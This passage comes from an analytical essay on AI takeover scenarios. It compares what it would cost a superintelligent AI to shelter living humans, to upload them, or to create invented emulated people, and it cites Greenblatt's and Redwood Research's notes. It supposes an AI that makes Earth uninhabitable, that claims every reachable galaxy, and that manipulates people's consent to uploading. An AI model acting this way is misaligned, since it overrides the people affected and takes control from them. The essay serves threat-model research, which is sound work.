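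An AI in a hurry could preserve everyone's brains chemically and scan them later, but that would kill people with no guarantee of bringing them back. If it instead kept them in shelters until it was ready to scan them, it would need resources for both the shelters and the scans. Once the shelters were built, saving on upkeep would give it very little reason to scan anyone. For an AI that has to save the people now alive, keeping them alive may therefore take fewer resources than scanning them, at least for the first few thousand years.

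### Why invented people have an advantage

An invented person has no original to copy. Such a person could be an emulation with a made-up past or a simulated character, and needs no scan of their own. The AI would still have to work out the rules by which neurons operate and change, but *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that this is closer to a one-time expense for everybody, because people differ mostly in how their neurons connect. The costs of creating emulations are then:

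cost per upload = one scan + (research ÷ number of people)

cost per invented person = (reference scans + research) ÷ number of people

Suppose each scan costs $4 billion and the research costs $10 billion, near the top of that analysis's range. Creating eight billion invented people from one reference brain would cost about $1.70 each, while each upload would still cost $4 billion. People based on a single brain might be too alike, but using a thousand reference brains would raise the cost to only about $490 per person. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic in this way because researchers will have to combine data from many brains.

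Simulated characters don't need a reference brain. The profiles Peng and colleagues used are about 32,000 tokens long. At 1 joule per token, a language model could write a profile that long with the energy a human body uses in about five minutes.

The advantage in timing may matter even more. To save the people now alive, the AI has to shelter or scan them before its industry makes the Earth uninhabitable, so it has to slow down at the start. It can create invented people at any time, even after it has claimed every galaxy it can reach, so they cause no delay. Their upkeep would take a small part of one star's output. By the earlier figures, a one-month delay would lose the AI over a billion times as much as giving up a whole star.

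Greenblatt's range of zero to three orders of magnitude therefore applies to uploads of people now alive, and the gap for invented people is much larger. In his notes, human survival doesn't include humans the AI creates later who have no connection to those now living, but an AI might count them. One commenter under Redwood Research's notes suggested that it could be content with a cheap imitation, as a plush toy can satisfy someone's wish for a pet.

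### When existing people's wishes count

The kindness Christiano described is a concern for what existing people want. An AI with that concern would gain nothing by inventing new people. It could still upload anyone willing. Greenblatt thinks an AI that cared about people's wishes would naturally avoid uploading those who regarded it as death, unless it had no better option, because keeping them physically alive would take so few extra resources.

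One commenter thought this was too specific to expect from an AI that was only slightly kind. The AI might decide it knew what people would want after a month's thought, or offer them a choice between a basic shelter and a simulated life with a thousand times the standard of living. The commenter expected most people to choose the simulation but doubted that their choice would count as real consent. Another thought many people, especially religious ones, would find uploading more frightening than death. Neither offered survey evidence. Refusing the simulation would protect people only if the AI took their answer at face value.

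For those who refused, the AI would have to compare ways of keeping them physically alive. In the earlier example, a budget of 100 units would cover shelters but might not be enough to save the Earth, which is probably what most of them would ask for.
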